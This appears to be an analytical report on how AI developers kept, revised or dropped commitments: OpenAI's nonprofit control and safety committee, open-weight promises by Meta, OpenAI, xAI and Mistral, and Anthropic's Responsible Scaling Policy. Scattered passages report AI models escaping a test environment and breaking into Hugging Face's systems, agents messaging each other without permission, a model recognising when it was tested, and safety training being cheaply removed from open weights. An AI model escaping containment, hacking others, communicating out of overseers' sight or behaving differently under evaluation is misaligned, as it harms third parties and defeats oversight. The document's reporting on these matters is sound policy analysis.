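| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
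| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit | Balanced against profit | Ahead of profit on safety and security, balanced elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
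| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charter clause on assisting a rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

The Foundation's 26% is an ordinary shareholding. Microsoft held about 27% when the deal closed, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the shares and warrant make up for the lost cap, because OpenAI has not published the terms of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant. *Not For Private Gain* also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

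The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. These shares let it appoint every director and remove any of them. As Bracy and Aguilar pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 shareholdings, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have had to vote to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, that figure would fall to about 83%.

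Bonta's conditions are in a contract that his office and OpenAI both signed, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings obtained nearly the same terms. The most important are:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. It has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions and can halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
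- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Within a year, at least one more director must do the same.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its Class N rights.

Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone, which makes these promises much harder to change than a page of principles. However, the Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares. California is entitled to notice but cannot veto the decision. To stop it, Bonta would have to go to court and argue that the directors had violated their duty to the charity.

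OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. The term surely covers releasing a model that could help build a biological weapon, but not setting subscription prices. The Pentagon agreement of February 2026 is a less clear case, and the public doesn't know whether the committee reviewed it.

Critics also noticed the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This is less damaging than it sounds, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter never contained the word, and the attorneys general put safety into the directors' legal duties, where it has more effect.

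### The first year under the conditions

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but noted that the dates and reasons are still unknown. A two-day delay to finish a report would be very different from a two-month delay that let a competitor launch first.

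Two months later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the investigation. It has not said whether the committee knew about the warning signs, which included agents exchanging messages without permission as early as May.

Part-time directors would have struggled to spot this on their own. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. At the same trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may have spoken more broadly than he intended, but the description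 is still odd because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

In September, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 conditions and presumed it compliant with eight more, on which little information is public. It found possible violations of three: putting the mission first on safety issues, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

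One condition not yet due was the appointment of a second nonprofit-only director. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He is a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and used to be a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. He is a much better choice than the condition required, since any director would have satisfied it.

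Christiano's appointment did not reduce the overlap between the boards. OpenAI had said that an existing director would move to the nonprofit's board alone, but it added Christiano to that board instead. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025, and nine of eleven did a year later.

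The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its most specific complaint concerned conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the conditions, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. The contract may have been a good one. The 2019 rules barred directors with a stake in OpenAI from voting on certain conflicts, but the public can't see how the current conflict policy handles a stake in a supplier.

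### Musk's lawsuit and the share sale

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to build a competitor, sued it for $150 billion, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. OpenAI replied that AI research needed more capital than a traditional nonprofit could raise, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was there.

In May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's suit against OpenAI because he had filed it too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the verdict is no evidence that it kept them.

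In early June, with the lawsuit no longer an obstacle, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a public share sale, AP (2026) reported. Within days, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). By September, press reports put the sale in 2027 or sooner.

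A listing need not end nonprofit control, because the Foundation can keep its Class N shares. It would add thousands of shareholders who expect a return, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will continue after the listing. Bracy and Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI explains these arrangements to investors. Shareholders and charity advocates both need to know when the Foundation can overrule the company.

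### California goes to court

California continued to scrutinize OpenAI after the 2025 agreement. In July 2026, Bracy and Aguilar wrote that Attorney General Bonta's office had replied to a records request by confirming an ongoing investigation. By early September the office had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and late that month it served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

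Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta considers the break-in "entirely foreseeable". The suit's other main claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

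Bonta could bring claims of deception and public nuisance against any company. A claim that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the mission would test the 2025 conditions more directly, and only an official who supervises charities could bring it. But the suit shows that Bonta, who approved the restructuring, is willing to take OpenAI to court, which makes his powers under the agreement more credible.

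### Does the nonprofit still control OpenAI?

In law, the nonprofit controls OpenAI. The Foundation appoints the directors, its committee can stop a release, and the attorneys general can enforce both arrangements. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) called this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. If Kolter's testimony is accurate, the committee has also used its power and the company has complied.

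Sceptics reply that the directors are meant to control themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Directors will seldom dismiss themselves from the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and a company whose two boards kept fighting would be hard to run.

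The overlap between the two boards is also less new than it sounds, because before 2025 the nonprofit's board, which included Altman, ran the whole enterprise. But those directors had one overriding duty, to the mission. Nine of the current directors sit on both boards. They owe a duty to the mission on the nonprofit's board and must also weigh shareholders' returns on the company's board, except on safety matters. The conditions require annual training on how to keep these duties separate, which can help an honest director recognise a conflict but can't provide more time or independent advice.

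The sceptics are right about most of OpenAI's business, where the nonprofit's control now amounts to choosing the company's directors, most of whom also sit on the nonprofit's own board. The legal reading is more convincing on safety, where the nonprofit has a real veto and two directors who don't sit on the company's board. The commitment to nonprofit control counts as "revised" because the nonprofit kept a narrower form of control, largely at the insistence of the attorneys general. The profit cap and the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI count as "dropped".

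The promise to stop competing is harder to classify. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that left it out. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the clause intact, and the 2025 conditions require the company to publish the Charter. The clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been binding. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise or said how it would carry it out.

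The condition for OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it may be close to being met. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right about the technology, a leading competitor could well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic is an obvious candidate. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its stated corporate purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI could answer that it will get there first, or that Anthropic doesn't qualify. It is fairest to call the commitment untested, because nobody has established that a rival meets the condition, though OpenAI wrote the condition in a way that always lets it deny that a rival has met it.

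### Anthropic's trust and xAI's lost status

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on and was never a charity. To protect its purpose, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. (It also has a role in reviewing the company's risk reports.)

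Anthropic's trustees are separate from the board they help choose, so Anthropic avoids what OpenAI's critics complain about most, the nonprofit's close ties to management. But the trust has weaker legal protection than OpenAI's nonprofit, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and no attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity.

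Musk's xAI had neither safeguard. In his May 2025 letter, Altman cited xAI and Anthropic as evidence that public benefit corporations had become standard among AGI developers. In August 2025, CNBC reported that xAI had given up its benefit status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its mission. xAI had not announced the change and did not need a charity regulator's approval to make it.

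## Promises of open weights

A company that promises open weights commits to letting anyone download and run its model. This differs from a red line, which is a promise not to do something. Meta made the best-known promises of open weights. It published its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026, and by October had settled on publishing some models while keeping its strongest one closed. OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral have also switched between publishing models and keeping them closed.

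### What Zuckerberg promised in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside a new version of Llama. Fortune (2025) quotes its central claims. Meta was taking the "next steps towards open-source AI becoming the industry standard", and Zuckerberg believed that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future". (Many developers object to the term "open source" for Llama because its licence restricts some users.)

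He also gave business reasons. Apple had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's platform again. And because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, it lost little by giving them away.

The essay didn't commit Meta to publishing any particular future model, or its best one. Zuckerberg had been more explicit three months earlier on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he said he had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible. Few people who read only the essay would have learned of that caveat.

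In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he added that some models were too big for most outsiders to run and that publishing them might mainly help competitors.

Meta gave this notice more than eight months before it first launched a major language model without releasing the weights, which is far better than changing course on launch day. But the notice was as vague as the original promise. A developer deciding whether to build a product on Llama couldn't have told from it whether Meta would release another Llama model.

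### April to October 2026

| 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open, with few restrictions |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| Shortly before 15 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open, with commercial limits |

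(The dates for versions 1.2 and 1.3 come from Mixpeek's *Muse Spark*, a software vendor's reference page.)

Meta built Muse Spark after Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025 and Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI research under Alexandr Wang. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Kahn pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) that the model was at first less available than the paid models of Meta's rivals. The public could use it only in Meta's products, and a few partners got a private preview for building software on it.

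Meta said in April that it hoped to open future versions, but it gave no date and named no model, so there was hardly a commitment to break. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported concern among developers, many of whom had built on Llama. They could keep using the Llama models they had downloaded, since Meta can't take those back, but they had no successor to move to.

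In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported that Meta claimed the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta also began selling outside developers access to it.

Meta made a firm promise of open weights on 10 August. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote only that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon", but its announcements that day were more specific. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported a promise to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within the next few weeks, while eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described a plan to open "a version of" Muse Spark. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta launches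 new open-weight AI models* (2026).

Meta immediately published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. It made Glimmer by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Glimmer's size as 30 billion parameters and its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop.

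### What Meta opened in October

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after the promise and slightly later than "the next few weeks" implied. By then it had also released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the model that had been its best at the time of the promise no longer was.

The published weights also differ from those of the model that Meta had been serving. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's engineers, explains that Muse Spark Open builds on the August release but has had extra safety post-training. In post-training, which follows training on the main body of data, the developer teaches a model how to answer and what to refuse. Meta can add filters when it runs a model itself, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters, so Meta tried to train more of the safeguards into the model. Muse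 Spark Open has the same base model as version 1.3, so those two also differ only in post-training.

A developer who wanted an exact copy of the August product therefore didn't get one. This is hard to call a broken promise, because the change addresses a risk that only the downloadable version has. The change could have made the model worse at some legitimate tasks, for example by making it refuse more security questions. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page for developers still lists version 1.2, and if Meta still serves that version, anyone can compare its answers with those of the downloadable version.

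Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each piece of text it produces. That makes it fast for its size, but the computer must still hold all 816 billion in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it at home on two top-end Apple desktops with a terabyte of memory between them. That leaves room for about 10 bits per parameter, and developers commonly use 16, so home users need a compressed copy. Most users will probably rent the model from a company that hosts it.

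Meta's licence is narrower than Glimmer's. Meta describes "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free, which implies that some can't. The weights may therefore differ greatly in value to a rival cloud company and a university laboratory.

Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. Wang explained to Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This is Meta's clearest statement of its policy so far, and it differs sharply from the impression Zuckerberg gave in 2024, when he said openness was the way forward and expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry.

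The general promise of 2024 therefore counts as "revised". Meta still publishes large models, but no longer its best. The specific promise of August counts as "kept under test" because Meta gave away a model it was charging for. The test was mild, though, since Meta had a newer version to sell and dozens of reporters had recorded the promise.

### Do Meta's reasons fit the timing?

Safety explains only some of Meta's choices. If the April version of Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish, it is odd that Meta published an almost certainly more capable version six months later. Meta had also found little to worry about in its own April tests. Kahn reports that the model refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. An outside tester, Apollo Research, found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring, but Meta did not consider this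 a reason to delay.

Meta has two plausible replies. Its extra safety training may have lowered the risk of publishing. And Chinese developers had published strong models of their own by October, so another one added less danger than if Meta had been first. But the second reply has nothing to do with how safe Muse Spark is, and it would justify publishing almost anything once a competitor had gone first. Safety better explains the nine-week wait and the decision to keep Muse Wonder closed.

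The commercial explanation fits nearly every date. Meta could give models away in 2024 because it wasn't selling them. Since then it has spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Wang's former company, offered researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and committed hundreds of billions to computing. It now sells access to its models, so publishing the newest one would undercut its own product. In the August essay, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable". Meta published its version of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching the original, a delay that may be a coincidence but is roughly long enough to protect such a lead.

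The main argument for openness in August was competition with China. Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be the world's best, and Nolan noted that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting uncomfortably close to the American frontier. But DeepSeek had already alarmed American companies in January 2025, well before Meta closed its weights, so if Chinese competition made openness urgent, it should have done so in April 2026 too. A more likely explanation is that Meta had nothing it was proud to publish until its new laboratory was working. Zuckerberg partly admits this in the essay when he says Meta can resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running".

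The China argument was also useful in Washington. In the same essay, Zuckerberg asked for looser rules on training data and defended distillation, which other American developers want the government to restrict. Meta needed an open model of its own to ask for favours on behalf of American open models. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and is pleased about it, which makes much more sense if the aim is for everyone to build on American technology than if it is to slow China down.

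Meta's interest in controlling the platform may have pushed it both toward open weights and away from them. In 2024, a free Llama was a way to stop OpenAI or Google from becoming a gatekeeper like Apple. By 2026, Meta had its own assistant, a coding product and a paid service for developers, so it had more reason to want people to use those. An open Muse Spark with a restrictive licence is a compromise that gets developers used to Meta's technology while leaving Meta some say over who profits from it.

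Kitson suggests another motive, an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that spares truly open models some paperwork. Glimmer may benefit, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, because the exemption excludes models that pose a systemic risk, and a licence with commercial limits may not count as open.

These reasons may all be sincere, but the commercial one best predicts what Meta did. It also implies that Meta will publish something like Muse Wonder only after it has a better model to sell.

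### OpenAI, xAI and Mistral

OpenAI never quite promised to release its models' weights, though its name suggests it did. In its 2015 announcement, it encouraged its researchers to publish their work and said it would share any patents, but it did not mention the weights of future models. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that the "open" meant everyone should benefit. The email became public only in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages until the full model was public, then withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its successors.

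OpenAI made a definite promise in March 2025, when Sam Altman announced an open-weight language model "in the coming months". The company postponed it twice that summer, the second time for more safety tests. On 5 August it published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Before the release, OpenAI had trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. This was the right test, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it in the same way.

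OpenAI kept that promise, at a modest price. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model whose weights it kept.

Elon Musk has made more promises about weights than any other AI executive, usually with dates:

- In March 2024 he said that xAI would open its Grok model that week. xAI published Grok-1 six days later, so he met the date.
- In February 2025, as Grok 3 came out, he described a general rule. xAI would open each version once the next was fully out, and Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months.
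- In early August 2025 he promised Grok 2 for the following week. It appeared on 23 August, about a week late, under a licence that forbids using it to train other companies' models. By then xAI had already launched Grok 4, so under Musk's general rule Grok 3 should have been open as well.
- The same day, he said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. February 2026 appears to have passed without it.

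Musk's rule is a better promise than anything Zuckerberg wrote, because outsiders can tell when xAI is late. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 late and then fell further behind schedule. It broke the rule when it released Grok 4 without publishing the weights of Grok 3, unless Musk could argue that Grok 4 was not yet "fully out". It would be unfair to rank Meta above xAI for missing no deadlines, because Meta never set any.

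Mistral let anyone download its first model, released in September 2023. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft and launched Mistral Large as a closed product, and some early supporters felt betrayed. It published Mistral Large 2 that July, but only for research and other non-commercial use. In 2025 it kept Mistral Medium 3 closed, then released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 license in December. In October 2026 it published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.

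Mistral seems to have always decided case by case how open to make its models, and those it calls "open" come with very different permissions. Even a small business must buy a separate licence to use some of the weights commercially, according to IntuitionLabs' guide to model licences. Free weights are good advertising for Mistral, which has fewer users than Meta or OpenAI, but it also needs paid products because it has no social network to fund its research.

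### Do Chinese developers still publish their best models?

Some AI companies do publish their models' weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 by publishing R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's, and Nolan still counted it among the leading open developers in August 2026. Alibaba has been less consistent, publishing many of its Qwen models but not releasing the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, when it launched in September 2025.

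In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company would not go closed, because building a strong technical community mattered more. This is the nearest thing to a promise of open weights from a Chinese company, and DeepSeek has published its main models since then. It is hard to say how much revenue it has given up by doing so. Many customers abroad would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company's servers, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. As long as openness brings DeepSeek users it couldn't otherwise reach, Liang's promise is mostly untested. It would be tested if DeepSeek built a model so good that foreign customers would pay for it even if they had to use it on the company's servers.

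### A promise that may be safer to break

Most AI safety commitments, such as Google's ban on weapons, make the public safer if the company keeps them. A promise of open weights is different because releasing the weights might help someone build a weapon, so the public may be safer if the company breaks its promise.

Wrongly releasing a model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. Meta can publish a withheld model later, but thousands of people may have copies of a released model the same day, and Meta could not recover them all even with a court order. Safety training gives limited protection, since users can train it away. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) showed that this could be done to one Llama 2 model for less than $200. Muse Spark Open supported further training from the day of its release. The ability to train a model further is the main reason to want open weights, but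 it helps people who want to remove safeguards as much as it helps a hospital that wants to add medical knowledge.

This is a strong argument for waiting, but waiting also has drawbacks, and Zuckerberg makes a serious case about them. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do today. Likewise, he argues, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would find and repair the weaknesses first. He cites Hugging Face, which relied on open models to patch its systems after a security incident in the summer of 2026. On this view, the worst outcome is that a few companies keep the most powerful AI for themselves, and a company that breaks its promise of open weights makes that outcome more likely.

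The argument works better for legal disputes than for hacking. A court hears both sides before it rules, while an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability. Even with the same AI, the owners of old equipment can't repair it as fast as an attacker can search it for flaws. Still, software can eventually be repaired, and defenders would be worse off without access to good models.

Biology is the hardest case for Zuckerberg. He accepts that a model that helps scientists design drugs could help others design harmful compounds, but notes that people have been able to make such compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would rather control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new cures. If harmful examples emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that has published a model's weights can adjust only its next release, and whoever caused the first harm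 still has the model, so this advice better suits a company that runs its models on its own servers.

After the essay appeared, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models hacking other companies, including one of Meta's own, and asked what made Meta think that anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Because closed models can also escape control, his objection applies to building such systems at all, not only to releasing their weights, and he called for a pause.

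In September, Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for companies to train advanced models and not release them. His position would be more convincing if Meta followed it fully. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* observed that Meta distributes its own AI widely through a product, not through downloadable weights. He can fairly answer that a closed product is better than nothing. But if the danger is that a few companies hold all the power, letting people use Muse Wonder on Meta's terms does little to reduce it.

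The two sides are closer on particular models than on principle. Hardly anyone thinks Muse Glimmer should be kept secret, and few people would publish a model that could walk an amateur through making a pandemic virus. The two sides disagree about when a model between those extremes becomes too dangerous to release, and about who should decide. In August Zuckerberg said that Meta was giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them, though he acknowledged that he controls the company. In October Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its safety framework. It published detailed results with the weights and promised the full evaluation report "soon". The full report should come before the weights, because a company can't withdraw published weights if outsiders find a mistake in the report.

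## Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026 and is not known to have paused training under it. Nine months later it delayed the training of its next model, although it was no longer committed to doing so.

### The policy of 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first frontier safety framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI policy research centre GovAI.

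For each capability threshold, the policy required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined and planned to complete them later.

The last text with the promise in it was version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Suppose that Anthropic tested a new model under that version and couldn't rule out that it would help an amateur build such a weapon:

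1. Anthropic had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.
2. Before selling it, Anthropic needed filters and monitoring that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.
3. If it couldn't do this immediately, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as having a weaker model answer the risky questions.
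4. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.
5. It also had to pause training on any equally or more capable model until level 3 security was in place.

The first version of the policy stated the pause more generally. In it, Anthropic wrote, "We commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this commitment to a critic who had called the conditions unclear, in an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The commitment is a red line in the full sense because it specifies both an action and the condition that triggers it, though Anthropic itself assessed whether that condition was met.

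### How the competitor clause widened

The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with defence.

Version 2, of October 2024, replaced the emergency with a more ordinary condition, set out in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

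A competitor no longer had to be malicious for the exception to apply. It only had to be careless and at about the same stage as Anthropic, which is a fair description of what Anthropic's founders feared from the industry all along. The clause did still require somebody else to reach the threshold first, or to be on the point of doing so. (OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in 2025.)

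### Compliance before 2026

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still describes in its log of policy updates:

- It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
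- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. They may therefore have understated what the model could do.
- The tests in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

These were small breaches of the policy's text, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. Only the third could have hidden a danger. In response, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months and removed the sixfold margin because nobody could measure it reliably. Both changes were sensible, and they also made the policy easier to comply with.

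Anthropic made two more changes shortly before it first needed level 3 safeguards. At the end of March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. Hubinger had cited a version of this commitment as proof that the policy would eventually stop Anthropic from scaling. Anthropic added new thresholds at the same time, but it still had not specified the level 4 safeguards.

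Then, on 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered threats from employees without such access. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards.

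Anthropic said that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible, but it would have been just as true in March. Anthropic made the change a week before the launch, which raises the suspicion that it couldn't have met the older wording in time. The change counts as "revised" because it was public and followed the amendment procedure, but it is close to the worst kind of amendment.

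The activation is the best evidence in the policy's favour. Anthropic wasn't certain that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution, which its rules required. It built classifiers to block dangerous requests about weapons and tightened its security, and it expected this work to take up 5 to 10% of its staff. The level 3 commitment therefore counts as "kept under test", although Anthropic had just made the test easier.

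### Version 3.0 compared with version 2.2

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new text is version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards; a pause in training if level 3 security is missing | A delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
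| Security against states | Protection from theft by state-level attackers, at minimum, once a model dramatically speeds up AI progress | A recommendation for the whole industry; Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security |
| AI research threshold | Two: automating an entry-level remote researcher, and doubling the pace of AI progress | One: doubling the pace |
| Recommendations to industry | Anthropic would advocate its own safeguards to others | A separate list, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
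| Reports | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models in internal use |
| Plans | Details of higher safety levels to follow | A public Roadmap of goals that are not binding |

The two remaining situations in which Anthropic must delay both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them.

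The promise does not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close to each other in AI development and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are responsible.

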